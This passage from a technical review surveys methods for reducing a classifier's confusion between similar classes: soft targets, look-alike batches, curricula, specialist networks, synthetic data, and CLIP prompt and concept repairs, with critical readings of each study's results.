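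*Label Smoothing++* (Chhabra, Venkateswara and Li, 2025) lets the network learn how to divide the target probability among the classes. Every cat image might have a target of 0.90 for cat, 0.08 for dog and 0.02 for truck. On Animals-10N, a dataset with five pairs of easily confused animals, the learned targets gave each animal's partner most of the spare probability. Accuracy was 85.0% with ordinary labels, 86.1% with uniform smoothing and 86.5% with learned targets. On 100 ImageNet classes, a ResNet-50 reached 84.0%, 84.6% and 85.1%. Uniform smoothing accounted for more than half of the improvement on each dataset, and learning which classes are similar added another 0.4 to 0.5 points. Overall accuracy doesn't show whether errors within the five animal pairs fell.

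In *Morphology-Aware Ambiguity Learning for Wafer Defect Decision Support*, Chu and Chung (2026) fixed the targets in advance. They classified maps of faulty chips on silicon wafers. Some defects fall between two official categories, such as a cluster of faults in the middle of a wafer that might reasonably count as "centre" or "donut". To find similar categories, they compared 23 measurements of each defect's position and shape instead of using a classifier's errors, which may reflect its own weaknesses.

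A setting called the diagonal mass controls how much probability stays with the true class. The table shows how much ends up elsewhere once the soft and hard labels are combined. The scores are F1 scores, which combine how many defects of each type the network finds with how often its labels are right, averaged over the eight types and four runs:

| Diagonal mass | Probability given to other defects | F1 with even targets | F1 with shape-based targets |
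|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15% | 0.922 | 0.918 |
| 0.8 | 2.4% | 0.912 | 0.925 |
| 0.9 | 0.6% | 0.915 | 0.915 |

Ordinary hard labels scored 0.918. Shape-based targets were clearly better than even ones only at 0.8, the value Chu and Chung had selected on validation data. The gain of 0.007 over hard labels at 0.8 is about one standard deviation between runs. At 0.9, the targets are almost identical to hard labels, yet they scored 0.003 lower, which gives some idea of how much these results vary by chance.

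The case for using the same similarities after training is stronger. When the network is less than 95% confident and its top two answers are similar defect types, the system gives both. This happened for 1.9% of wafers. Among these, the top answer matched the official label 77% of the time, and one of the two answers matched it 95% of the time. For an ambiguous pair, giving both answers may be more useful than trying to force the classes apart.

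### Choosing a direction

The two approaches assume different causes of confusion. A margin makes most sense when the labels are right and people can tell two classes apart, but the network confuses them even on its training pictures. The penalty then has violations to correct, and there is a useful difference for the network to learn. Margins also seem promising when training reinforces a bias, as it did with CLIP's guesses.

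If the network separates the training pictures almost perfectly but still confuses new ones, adding a margin to the loss leaves little to correct. Pulling predictions together is then more promising, especially with few examples per class. If people also disagree about how to label the pictures, it is better to use softer targets or let the network answer with two labels.

These conditions are mostly inferences from separate experiments, because none of the studies tried both directions on the same confused pair. The pair I and L would be a good test case because it produces hundreds of errors, and relabelling could separate the ambiguous strokes from those a better network should recognise. A margin might help with the recognisable strokes, and softer targets would suit the ambiguous ones.

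## Does it help to change the data, the order of training or the division of labour?

Margins and soft targets change the loss. A developer can also keep the basic classification loss and change the training data, which pictures the network trains on together, the order in which it learns the classes, or whether one network handles all the classes. A fair test of any of these changes needs a baseline with the same amount of data and computing power, because more of either usually improves accuracy on its own.

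### Filling batches with look-alikes

A network learns from small batches of pictures, and in a task with thousands of classes, two similar classes rarely appear in the same batch. This matters most for losses that compare pictures directly with each other. Such losses are common in metric learning, which trains a network to put pictures of the same thing close together in the latent space.

In 2015, Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, in *FaceNet*, trained a face recognition system this way. Each training example is a triplet: an anchor photograph, a second photograph of the same person (the positive) and one of somebody else (the negative). If $d_p$ and $d_n$ are the squared distances from the anchor's embedding to the other two, the loss is

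$$\max(0,\; d_p - d_n + 0.2) .$$

If the anchor is 0.3 from the positive and 1.5 from the negative, the loss is 0 and the network learns nothing from the triplet. Many random triplets also have zero loss, so it seems sensible to search for the negative closest to the anchor.

The closest negatives are often labelling mistakes. Suppose the anchor shows Anna, and two of the 10,000 training photographs labelled as other people actually show her. Those two will probably be closest to the anchor. The search would then pick a mislabelled photograph almost every time, although only 0.02% of the candidates are mislabelled, and training would push photographs of Anna apart. Schroff and colleagues warn that mislabelled and poor-quality photographs would dominate such a search. Guo found a similar concentration of wrong labels among the ImageNet pictures that every network misclassified.

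The hardest negatives can also make every embedding collapse to the same point early in training. If the negative is closer than the positive, the loss is above 0.2, and the network can reduce it to exactly 0.2 by giving all photographs the same embedding.

Schroff and colleagues therefore used "semi-hard" negatives, which are farther away than the positive but within the margin. If the positive is at 0.3, the negative must lie between 0.3 and 0.5. This rule excludes a mislabelled photograph of Anna at 0.1, but one at 0.4 could still be chosen. *Theoretical Guarantees of Deep Embedding Losses Under Label Noise* (2018) finds that giving harder negative pairs more weight makes the triplet loss less resistant to wrong labels.

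In *Hard negative examples are hard, but useful*, Xuan, Stylianou and colleagues (2020) worked out why training on the hardest negatives fails and changed the loss to make such training feasible.

Choosing hard pairs within a batch only helps if the batch contains some. In *Doppelganger Mining for Face Representation Learning*, Smirnov, Melnikov and colleagues (2017) trained on images of 20,000 people, with 27 people per batch in their first experiments. If those batches were drawn at random, only about one in 770 of the batches containing a given person would also contain that person's closest look-alike.

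One method keeps a list with one look-alike for each person. Whenever a person appears in a batch, it records the wrong person who got the highest score. It fills later batches partly with people chosen at random and partly with look-alikes from the list. The classification loss already computes the scores, so the method adds almost no computation.

They compared this with random batches, using the same network and 300,000 training steps. The test covered 1,000 new people, with one reference photograph of each. The figures show what share of the test photographs the system could identify while keeping 99% of its answers correct:

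| Loss added to the classification loss | Random batches | Batches with look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 78.8% |
| Lifted embedding loss | 79.2% | 80.2% |
| Margin-based loss | 78.3% | 87.7% |
| Both | 78.2% | 87.5% |

The gain was about 1 point without the margin-based loss and more than 9 with it. That loss favours the pairs in a batch that violate its margin most, so training with it can benefit from look-alikes. The people in the test set weren't in the training data, so the results show that the network became better at distinguishing faces in general but don't show whether it made fewer errors on the chosen pairs.

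### Practising on confusable classes

Li, Han and colleagues (2020) applied a similar idea to few-shot learning in *Confusable Learning for Large-class Few-Shot Classification*. A few-shot system must recognise new classes from a few labelled pictures of each (here, five). Such systems usually train on many small practice tasks with randomly chosen classes. Confusable Learning instead picks a target class at random and adds "distractor" classes that the system tends to confuse with it.

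To find them, it uses a soft confusion matrix, which averages probabilities instead of counting wrong predictions:

$$C_{ij} = \text{average of } p(j \mid x) \text{ over pictures } x \text{ of class } i .$$

The chance of drawing a class as a distractor is proportional to its entry in the target class's row of the matrix. If cat pictures get average probabilities of 0.16 for dog, 0.02 for truck and 0.02 for bus, the first distractor is a dog 80% of the time. The matrix changes during training, so classes that the system learns to separate appear together less often.

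Li and colleagues added this to four existing methods and averaged five runs of each:

| New classes in the test | Accuracy with ordinary tasks | Gain from confusable tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2,636 handwritten characters | 66.1% to 69.9% | 3.0 to 8.6 points |
| 674 kinds of fungi | 7.0% to 7.9% | 0.1 to 0.7 points |
| 410 ImageNet classes | 4.8% to 7.8% | 0.3 to 0.7 points |

Training on confusable tasks gave better results in all 12 comparisons. For the ImageNet result, the system was trained on animals and plants and tested on artifacts, so some of what it learned from confusable classes seems to have carried over to very different ones.

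Another of their experiments works as a control for the choice of distractors. When they stopped updating the matrix, all its entries stayed equal, so the distractors were chosen at random. For one method on the handwritten characters, accuracy then fell from 73.2% to below 70%, about the same as with ordinary tasks (69.9%). The gain therefore came from choosing confusable classes, not from the new task format.

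### Broad groups before similar classes

Look-alike batches make training harder. Stretcu, Platanios and colleagues (2021), in *Coarse-to-Fine Curriculum Learning*, made it easier at first by postponing the distinctions between similar classes:

1. **Measure similarity.** Train an ordinary network and compare the weights $w_c$ that its last layer uses for each class. Two classes are similar if the cosine distance between their weights is small.
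2. **Build a hierarchy.** Join each class to its most similar class, then join the resulting groups in the same way until only a few broad groups remain.
3. **Train on the broadest groups.** Start a new network with random weights. It still gives a probability to every class, but the loss only considers the total for the correct group:

$$L = -\log \sum_{c \text{ in the correct group}} p_c$$

4. **Move to finer groups.** Keep the network's weights and repeat the training at each level of the hierarchy.
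5. **Finish with the original classes,** using the ordinary cross-entropy loss.

Suppose a cat picture gets probabilities of 0.5 for cat, 0.4 for dog and 0.1 for truck. While cats and dogs are in the same group, the loss is only 0.11, because their combined probability is 0.9. In the final stage the loss rises to 0.69, and the network has to separate cats from dogs.

The early stages are short. Together they last as many epochs as the ordinary network needs to reach 90% of its best validation accuracy, typically 5% to 10% of the whole training run. The baseline was the same type of network trained directly on the original classes, and the results are averages over five runs:

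| Network | Dataset | Baseline accuracy | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | CIFAR-10 | 70.9% | 0.69 |
| Small convolutional network | CIFAR-100 | 35.9% | 3.31 |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 76.1% | 1.08 |
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-100 | 77.2% | 2.20 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-100 | 80.1% | 0.55 |
| ResNet-18 | Tiny ImageNet | 65.0% | 0.12 |

The gains were often larger with less data. The ResNet-18 gained 4.61 points when trained on only 10,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-100 images. But the gain on Tiny ImageNet was smaller than its standard error.

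The order of training seems to matter, since the small network gained only 0.69 points when it learned all levels of the CIFAR-100 hierarchy at once. The choice of groups matters too. In an experiment with artificial pictures of 30 coloured shapes, grouping similar classes raised accuracy from 39% to 55%, while random groups left it at 39% and separating similar classes first lowered it to 35%.

Stretcu and colleagues also tried using the confusion matrix to build the hierarchy, but found three drawbacks:

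- **Unequal class sizes.** If one class has far more training pictures than the rest, the network may confuse every other class with it. The first step would then join all classes into a single group, leaving no intermediate stages.
- **Missing links.** Suppose willows are confused only with palms, and oaks only with pines. The two pairs have no confusion between them, so they may not join until the top of the hierarchy, although all four are trees.
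- **Asymmetry.** Cats may be mistaken for dogs more often than the reverse, but many clustering algorithms need a symmetric distance. Adding the matrix to its transpose fixes this.

These are good reasons when the aim is a complete hierarchy, but they matter less to someone who only wants a list of confused pairs. The confusion matrix also worked nearly as well in the experiment with shapes, gaining 13.5 points against 15.7 for the weights, a difference of only about 1.3 standard errors. Comparing weights has a weakness, because complete neural collapse would make all pairs of classes equally similar. Comparing them early in training may avoid this, and Stretcu and colleagues found that a short run on part of the data gave mostly the same similarities.

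### Specialists for confusable classes

A developer can add networks that concentrate on similar classes instead of training one network differently. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean tried this in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) on JFT, an internal Google collection of 100 million pictures with 15,000 labels. Google had spent about six months training its main network, the generalist, so training several more like it was impractical.

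"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" grouped classes that a generalist model tended to predict together. It did this by clustering the columns of the covariance matrix of the model's predictions, which requires no true labels. One group contained bridges, viaducts and chimneys, and another contained car models. Each of 61 specialist models covered 300 classes and put everything else in a single "dustbin" class. A specialist started with the generalist's weights, then trained on pictures drawn half from its own classes and half from the rest.

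For a new picture, the generalist makes the first prediction. The system then runs every specialist that covers the predicted class, and looks for the class probabilities $q$ that minimise

$$KL(p^g, q) + \sum_m KL(p^m, q) ,$$

where $p^g$ and $p^m$ are the probabilities from the generalist and the specialists, and $KL$ is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

Adding specialist networks raised accuracy from 25.0% to 26.1%. The number of correct answers rose by 3.4% for classes with one specialist and by 14.1% for those with ten or more. This fits the idea that specialists help, but averaging several networks usually improves accuracy even if none of them specialises. A fairer baseline would use the same computing power for extra networks trained on random groups of classes.

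In *HD-CNN*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2014) set aside part of the training data, much as Nouri later did with the discovery set, and measured a network's confusion matrix on that part. They then divided the classes into groups using spectral clustering, which groups the nodes of a graph by their links. Each group got its own copy of the network's later layers, and all the groups shared the early layers.

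The final prediction is an average of the specialists' predictions, weighted by the probability that the picture belongs to each group. If the groups don't overlap, a cat picture sent only to the vehicle specialist can't be classified correctly. Yan and colleagues therefore let a class join several groups. With nine groups on CIFAR-100, a class joined any group whose average predicted probability across that class's held-out pictures was at least 2.2%.

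The table gives error rates, so lower is better:

| Method | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet, smaller network | ImageNet, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 35.3% | 39.8% | 24.8% |
| Average of two or three networks | 35.1% | 38.5% | 24.0% |
| One network with twice as many filters | 34.3% | – | – |
| Specialists with separate groups | – | 38.4% | – |
| Specialists with overlapping groups | 32.6% | 36.7% | 23.7% |

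Specialists beat the alternatives in every column when their groups overlapped, but with separate groups they were hardly better than an average of three ordinary networks. The advantage was also only 0.3 points for VGG-16, the strongest network. On CIFAR-100, part of the gain came from an extra term in the loss that kept the share of pictures sent to each group steady. Without it, the error was 33.2%, still about 1 point lower than the wider network's. Yan and colleagues reported results for the number of groups and amount of overlap that did best in testing, which may slightly inflate the gain.

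These networks are more than a decade old, and current classifiers make fewer errors for specialists to correct, so the gains are a poor guide to how much specialists would help today. An ordinary average is still the right comparison.

### New pictures where the classifier is uncertain

Image generators can produce training pictures for the cases that a classifier finds difficult. In *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice*, Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers entirely on generated pictures and tested them on real ones. Their method, Deliberate Practice, starts with an ordinary generated dataset. Whenever accuracy on real validation pictures stops improving, it adds newly generated pictures that the current classifier is uncertain about.

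The method measures uncertainty by the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which is highest when all classes are equally likely. The generator gradually turns random noise into a picture, and at each step the method nudges the picture towards higher entropy. A picture that might be either a cat or a dog has high entropy, so the method can produce pictures that fall between confused classes without choosing the pairs in advance.

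The baseline used pictures generated without this guidance, and the classifiers trained for the same number of steps. Deliberate Practice was more accurate at every dataset size. On 100 ImageNet classes, it matched the baseline's best result with 400,000 pictures instead of 3 million. On all 1,000 classes, it was more accurate with 640,000 pictures than the baseline was with 13 million.

Those are large reductions, but real pictures still worked much better. In longer runs on all 1,000 classes, Deliberate Practice reached 55.1% accuracy with 9.1 million generated pictures, while a classifier trained on 1.3 million real ones reached 82.6%. Too much guidance also reduced accuracy, probably because it produced harmful outliers. The hardest negatives cause a similar problem: if guidance pushes a generated cat too far towards a dog, the label "cat" may no longer be right.

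Dobhal and Singh (2026), in *Concentration, Not Uncertainty*, found no benefit from a similar strategy. They grouped unlabelled real pictures into 75 clusters and added 1,000 generated pictures to a training set of 4,447, favouring the clusters where the model was least certain. Their task was to outline camouflaged animals rather than classify pictures, but their controls would be just as useful for classifiers.

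Over eight runs per method, using uncertainty in each cluster to choose the 1,000 pictures scored 0.0024 higher than choosing them at random, on a scale from 0 to 1. That difference was too small to count under the threshold set in advance, which was twice the standard deviation between runs, which was 0.0069. Using the model's true error in each cluster instead of uncertainty didn't help either.

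Targeted pictures come from particular clusters, and from fewer clusters than random ones do. To separate these two effects, Dobhal and Singh kept the same uneven amounts but assigned them to different clusters. The scores were no worse even when most of the pictures came from the clusters where the model was *most* certain. A similar control for Deliberate Practice would show whether its pictures help because the classifier is uncertain about them or because they are more unusual.

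The two results don't necessarily conflict. Deliberate Practice generated complete new images and used hundreds of thousands of them. Dobhal and Singh's generator only painted new backgrounds around existing animals, so it couldn't supply new examples of a difficult shape. Their clusters were also poorly separated, and only about a fifth of the variation in error was between clusters.

Other recent work also gives mixed results:

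- Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Need All the Synthetic Data?*, generated variations of only the 30% to 40% of training pictures that a network was slow to learn. This worked better than generating variations of the whole dataset, and improved results by up to 2.8% over training without them.
- *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* (2026) found limited gains in specialised tasks, including the classification of welds. Classifiers recognised the generated pictures more easily than matched real ones, so the new pictures may have added few difficult cases.
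- *Label-Efficient Learning for Ground-Based Sky-Image Classification* (2026) tested targeted labelling of real pictures. Choosing the pictures with the most uncertain predictions increasingly selected two easily confused groups of clouds, but accuracy improved little compared with the same number of labels chosen without this targeting.

Generating pictures for a specific confused pair is harder if the generator can't draw the difference. *Beyond Objects* (2025) gives the example of the Boeing 747-300 and 747-400. Its method adapts the generator with a few real pictures, then mixes backgrounds and poses across classes so that the classifier can't rely on them.

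*Synthetic Data Augmentation using Pre-trained Diffusion Models for Long-tailed Food Image Classification* (2025) targets similar classes more directly. For each food, it finds the most similar other food in the latent space and steers the generator away from it. This should produce clearer examples, whereas Deliberate Practice looks for borderline ones. Clear examples are less likely to have wrong labels, but they may teach the classifier less about the boundary between classes.

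People can check borderline pictures before they enter the training data. In *Fine-grained Categorization and Dataset Bootstrapping using Deep Metric Learning* (2015), annotators marked pictures that the model had wrongly assigned to a class, which then served as hard negatives in training. Checking takes annotators' time, but it addresses the main weakness of searching for hard pairs automatically.

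### Costs and effects on other classes

Most of these methods add work only during training, but specialists also make every prediction more expensive:

| Method | Extra cost in training | Extra cost in use |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alike batches | One stored number per class | None |
| Confusable tasks | 0.07 seconds per step to update part of the matrix, or 1.43 for all of it | None |
| Coarse-to-fine curriculum | A first network to measure similarity, although a short run may be enough | None |
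| Hinton and colleagues' specialists | A few days, after many weeks for the generalist | Any relevant specialists, plus a calculation to combine the predictions |
| HD-CNN on CIFAR-100 | Nine extra sets of later layers | About 2.5 times the time and 2.4 times the memory |
| Deliberate Practice | 1.82 times as long per guided picture | None |

Even if all 400,000 pictures in the Deliberate Practice experiment had needed guidance, they would have taken about as long to generate as 730,000 ordinary pictures, which is about a quarter of the baseline's 3 million.

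Training more heavily on some classes can harm others. If cats and dogs appear more often in training than in real use, the classifier may predict them too often. Hinton and colleagues corrected for this in their specialist models by raising the score of the "dustbin" class, which combines all the classes outside a specialist's focus, after training.

Their system also can't lower accuracy on classes that have no specialist. A specialist runs only if the generalist predicts one of the specialist's classes, and that prediction is already wrong if the picture belongs to a class without a specialist. About half of the test pictures came from such classes, and the number classified correctly didn't change.

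Methods that retrain the whole network offer no such guarantee. Overall accuracy rises whenever retraining fixes more errors than it adds, even if some classes get worse. For example, removing 20 errors between cats and dogs while adding 15 errors on foxes would raise overall accuracy, but the classifier would be worse for someone who mainly needs to recognise foxes.

Targeting can also direct generated pictures to cases that hardly matter. In Dobhal and Singh's experiment, one of the two source collections supplied 25% of the unlabelled pool but received 52% of the generated pictures. The two clusters that received the most generated pictures contained only seven of the 2,026 test pictures.

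## How can confusion be repaired in a model that is already trained?

Many image classifiers now start from a large pretrained model such as CLIP, which learned to match pictures with text. Retraining such a large model to fix a few confused pairs of classes takes a lot of computation, so developers usually keep most of its weights and change something smaller, such as the text that represents each class or a few added layers.

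### Class names as weights

To classify a picture, CLIP compares its embedding $h$ with the embedding $t_c$ of a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a cat". Shao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CAPT*, give the formula:

$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{e^{\cos(h,\, t_c)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\cos(h,\, t_j)/\tau}}$$

The constant $\tau$ controls how strongly small differences in similarity affect the probabilities. Suppose a picture has cosine similarities of 0.30 with cat, 0.28 with dog and 0.24 with truck. With a $\tau$ of 0.01, the scores are 30, 28 and 24, and the probabilities are about 0.88, 0.12 and 0.002. The text embeddings replace the weights $w_c$ of an ordinary classifier, so a developer can add a class just by writing its name, but a poor name gives a poor boundary.

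Confusion between similar classes causes a large share of CLIP's errors. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, located the part of each image that the prediction depended on and asked GPT-4o whether the predicted and true classes look alike. On ImageNet, 46.6% of the errors were confusions between similar classes, such as chimpanzees and siamangs (a kind of gibbon), and only 9.1% came mainly from the background. This count assumes that ImageNet's labels are correct, so some of the predictions counted as errors are probably right.

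### Close names and close pictures

With all embeddings scaled to length 1, the difference between a picture's similarities to the names "cat" and "dog" is $h \cdot (t_{cat} - t_{dog})$. If the two names have a cosine similarity of 0.95, $t_{cat} - t_{dog}$ has length 0.32, so the difference cannot exceed 0.32.

The closer two names are, the more sensitive the boundary between them is to wording. If an irrelevant detail of the text shifts one name sideways by 0.1, the boundary tilts by about 18° when the names are 0.32 apart, and by about 6° when they are 1 apart. Closeness alone doesn't cause errors, because the boundary lies halfway between the names and stays in place if both move the same distance towards each other.

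If the image embeddings of cats and dogs also overlap, no choice of class names will separate the two classes completely, so the repair has to change the image embeddings too.

One way to tell these problems apart is to replace the class names and keep the pictures the same. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this with 102 kinds of flowers in *Stability-Aware Self-Training for CLIP under Cross-Modal Anchoring Mismatch*. CLIP's accuracy was 60.6% with the flowers' names. Replacing each name with the average image embedding of two labelled pictures of that flower raised accuracy to 77.1%, before any further training. Many of the errors therefore came from the names, although the labelled pictures also supplied information that the names didn't.

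### Training on the model's own mistakes

Prompt tuning adds lists of trainable numbers to the input of a model like CLIP and leaves its original weights fixed. CAPT, which Shao and colleagues published in March 2026, builds on this approach by training small extra modules on the model's own mistakes:

1. **Store the errors.** Run an already tuned model on labelled pictures, and file each misclassified picture under the class that the model wrongly predicted.
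2. **Find the rivals.** For each training picture, treat the model's top guess as the true class. Give every other class $i$ the score

$$S_i = \left(1 + \frac{n_i}{\sum_j n_j}\right) C_i ,$$

where $C_i$ is the model's confidence in class $i$ for this picture and $n_i$ is the number of stored errors between class $i$ and the top guess. Keep the five highest.

3. **Pick one confusing picture per rival.** Among the stored errors for that rival, take the one whose embedding is most similar to the current picture's.
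4. **Describe the classes.** A language model writes what the confused classes have in common and how they differ.
5. **Train the modules.** They combine these descriptions with the overall picture and its local details. The loss is low when each picture in the group matches its own text better than the others, and each text matches its own picture.

Suppose the top guess is cat, with a confidence of 0.12 in dog and 0.10 in fox. If the stored errors for cat include 5 with dogs and 15 with foxes, the scores are 0.15 for dog and 0.175 for fox, so fox moves ahead of dog. Past errors can at most double a class's score, so a rival class with very low confidence for this picture will rarely be chosen.

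Shao and colleagues tested the method on 11 datasets, including ImageNet, pets, cars, textures and satellite photographs. They trained on 16 pictures per class for some of the classes, then tested on both these familiar classes and new ones. The comparison that matters most is with PromptKD, an earlier prompt-tuning method that also supplied CAPT's stored errors:

| Version | Familiar classes | New classes |
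|---|---|---|
| PromptKD | 86.96% | 80.73% |
| Full CAPT | 87.41% | 80.90% |
| True labels instead of top guesses | 86.94% | 79.52% |
| Random pictures instead of confusing ones | 86.86% | 79.55% |
| Without the module that combines the two kinds of information | 85.23% | 65.17% |
| Confusing pictures only | 83.28% | 63.41% |
| Class descriptions only | 80.69% | 64.39% |

The gain on familiar classes is 0.45 points, and more than four-fifths of it comes from two datasets, one of textures and one of human actions. There may be no gain on new classes, because the paper's 11 separate results for CAPT average 80.73%, the same as PromptKD's average, not 80.90%. With familiar and new classes combined, CAPT did better than PromptKD on six datasets and worse on five.

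The test with random pictures is the most useful of the component tests. Choosing confusing pictures instead of random ones added 0.55 points on familiar classes and 1.35 on new ones, so the choice seems to matter within this method. But the version with random pictures did worse than PromptKD, so part of this benefit only offsets a loss caused by the rest of the system. The last three rows are even further below PromptKD on new classes. They show that CAPT needs its combining module, but not that information about confusion improves on PromptKD.

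Shao and colleagues also report that CAPT corrected 50.72% of the stored errors, but the error rate on familiar classes only fell from 13.0% to 12.6%. Removing half of all errors on those classes would have lowered it to about 6.5%. The stored pictures also served as training examples, and the correction rate ignores any new errors. When plain CLIP supplied the stored errors, the correction rate was higher, at 64%, but accuracy on familiar classes was only 73.6%.

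The method also depends on the quality of the confusing pictures. Adding 5% random noise to them lowered accuracy on familiar classes to 79.9%. Some of the confusion may not need repair. In one dataset, the model labelled "cougar body" as "cougar face" eight times, but a photograph of a cougar often shows both.

### Descriptions that avoid the neighbours

Liu and colleagues' November 2026 method trains CLIP on its own predictions, as Wang and colleagues did with their pair margins. The new method has two parts, and only one changes the text.

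The text part first finds each class's neighbours, the classes whose names have a cosine similarity above 0.8 with its own. Gemini 2.5 Pro then lists 10 to 15 distinctive features of each class, working only from the class names. The method scores each feature by its highest similarity to any neighbour's name and adds features to the class's text, lowest score first, until the text reaches its length limit. For example, if "four legs" has a similarity of 0.7 with "dog" and "retractable claws" has 0.4, the method adds "retractable claws" to the cat's text first.

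This rule checks that a feature doesn't resemble the neighbours, but not that it's visible in the pictures. A cat's claws, for example, rarely show in photographs. The rule also finds neighbours by comparing names, so it can miss classes that look alike but have very different names.

The image part represents each class by an average image embedding as well as a text. It builds the average mainly from pictures whose predicted class has stayed the same throughout training, since these guesses are more often right. Liu and colleagues tested the parts separately, with two labelled pictures per class:

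| Parts used | Satellite photographs (EuroSAT) | Birds (CUB) | Textures (DTD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 91.7% | 58.4% | 59.6% |
| Text only | 91.8% | 59.9% | 62.8% |
| Image only | 93.2% | 64.7% | 61.1% |
| Both | 94.7% | 66.1% | 63.4% |

On its own, the text part added 0.1 points for satellite photographs, 1.5 for birds and 3.2 for textures. When combined with the image part, it added a further 1.5, 1.4 and 2.3 points respectively. The full method was more accurate than Wang and colleagues' in all 18 comparisons, but for birds most of the improvement came from the image part.

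Another experiment swapped the class texts between the two systems. In Liu and colleagues' system, replacing Wang and colleagues' texts with Liu and colleagues' raised accuracy on birds from 64.0% to 66.1%, but lowered it from 86.2% to 85.3% on a second satellite dataset, RESISC45. In Wang and colleagues' system, the same replacement lowered accuracy on birds from 58.0% to 56.9%. Liu and colleagues suggest that RESISC45 is difficult because classes such as "railway" and "railway station" share most of their features, which would limit how well a list of features can separate them.

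The new texts moved the names apart. For confusable flowers, the average similarity between neighbouring names fell from 0.85 to 0.74. The share of pictures that changed label from one epoch to the next also fell, from 10.7% to 9.1%. But a picture can keep the same wrong label throughout training, so the second drop doesn't show how many confusions between neighbours disappeared. To find that out, one would need to count the errors within each pair before and after the change.

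### Removing misleading concepts

Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Intervening in Black Box*, repair ordinary classifiers, using CLIP only as a tool. Their method builds a simple copy of the network's reasoning about the confused classes, corrects the copy, and trains the network to match it:

1. **Choose the classes.** Count the errors between each pair of classes on validation pictures and select the classes in the worst pairs.
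2. **Score the concepts.** Find the parts of a picture that the network relies on. CLIP compares them with a list of phrases from ChatGPT, such as "shade of purple", to give each phrase a score.
3. **Copy the reasoning.** Train a linear layer to predict the network's scores for the confused classes from the phrase scores alone.
4. **Remove harmful concepts.** Add up how much each phrase lowered the score of the true class or raised the score of a wrong prediction. Set the weights of the worst phrases to zero for the class concerned.
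5. **Pass the change back.** Train the original network to match the corrected copy on the confused classes and its own earlier predictions on all others.

Suppose a cat picture scores 0.5 for "four legs", and the copy gives this phrase a weight of 0.2 for cat and 0.8 for dog. The phrase then adds 0.1 to the cat score and 0.4 to the dog score. Setting the phrase's dog weight to zero removes the 0.4, which may be enough to correct the prediction.

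Accuracy rose in all 24 combinations of network and dataset. The largest gain was 2.64 points, from 80.92% to 83.56%, for an NFResNet50 on CIFAR-10. The average gain for each of the six networks was about 1 point.

Xiong and colleagues also tried removing random concepts, using two networks on flowers, birds and aircraft. They needed this control because the last step gives the network extra training on the validation pictures whichever concepts are removed. Random removal gained an average of 0.30 points over the six comparisons and targeted removal gained 0.72, so choosing the harmful concepts accounts for a little over half of the targeted gain. They picked the number of concepts to remove by taking the best of several runs, which may favour the targeted version.

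The corrections mostly involved the intended classes. On flowers, the method corrected 144 errors across three networks, and 92 of them had one of the confused classes as either the true class or the original wrong prediction. The gains were much smaller when Xiong and colleagues applied the method to every class at once, probably because a simple copy can't reproduce how the network distinguishes so many classes.

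The phrases are less convincing as explanations. In one example, the network misclassified a sword lily as a bougainvillea, and the method removed "prominent spadix in the center of the flower". The importance of the matching image region fell from 0.11 to 0.05 and the prediction became correct. But neither plant has a spadix, the fleshy spike found in arum lilies. The phrase presumably matched some other feature at the centre of the flower. For a pair of terns, one phrase described a duck. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that language models can produce unsuitable concepts and suggest checking them by hand.

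### Fine distinctions in general multimodal models

General multimodal models, which answer questions about pictures in ordinary language, still make visual mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models in November 2026 on 544 questions that most people find easy. The top five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. An AI judge attributed 73% of the wrong answers across all 18 models to visual perception, and a second judge gave nearly the same figure.

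This doesn't measure overlap in the latent space, because nobody compared the models' embeddings. Most of the visual errors also weren't confusions between similar classes. Misjudging a position, direction or path accounted for 31% of wrong answers, and miscounting objects for another 23%. A model can miscount the mugs in a photograph even if it never mistakes a mug for a glass. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) attributes 53% of 8,573 failures by 24 models to perception, but this category also includes errors about scale, geometry and direction.

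More reasoning doesn't help much with these errors. Kelly and colleagues grouped the questions into sets of four similar ones and counted how often a model answered all four correctly in all four tries at each. Switching Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high reasoning effort raised its score from 55% to 98% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on vision. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 90% on vision.

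*Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, June 2026) is closer to the problem of confused pairs. They used 280,000 pictures from 13 datasets of similar classes, such as bird species and aircraft models. They asked the models questions about the pictures, and separately tested whether the image embeddings could distinguish the classes. If the embeddings distinguish the classes but the answers are wrong, the model has probably failed to connect the image features with the right name.

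Both kinds of failure occurred, and the models still did worse than systems designed for fine distinctions. On satellite and aerial pictures, the main problem was understanding the categories, not telling the pictures apart. Training that matches pictures with text can also make similar classes harder to separate if the text is too general. For example, if the captions for two species of gull are both just "a bird", training does little to keep their embeddings apart.
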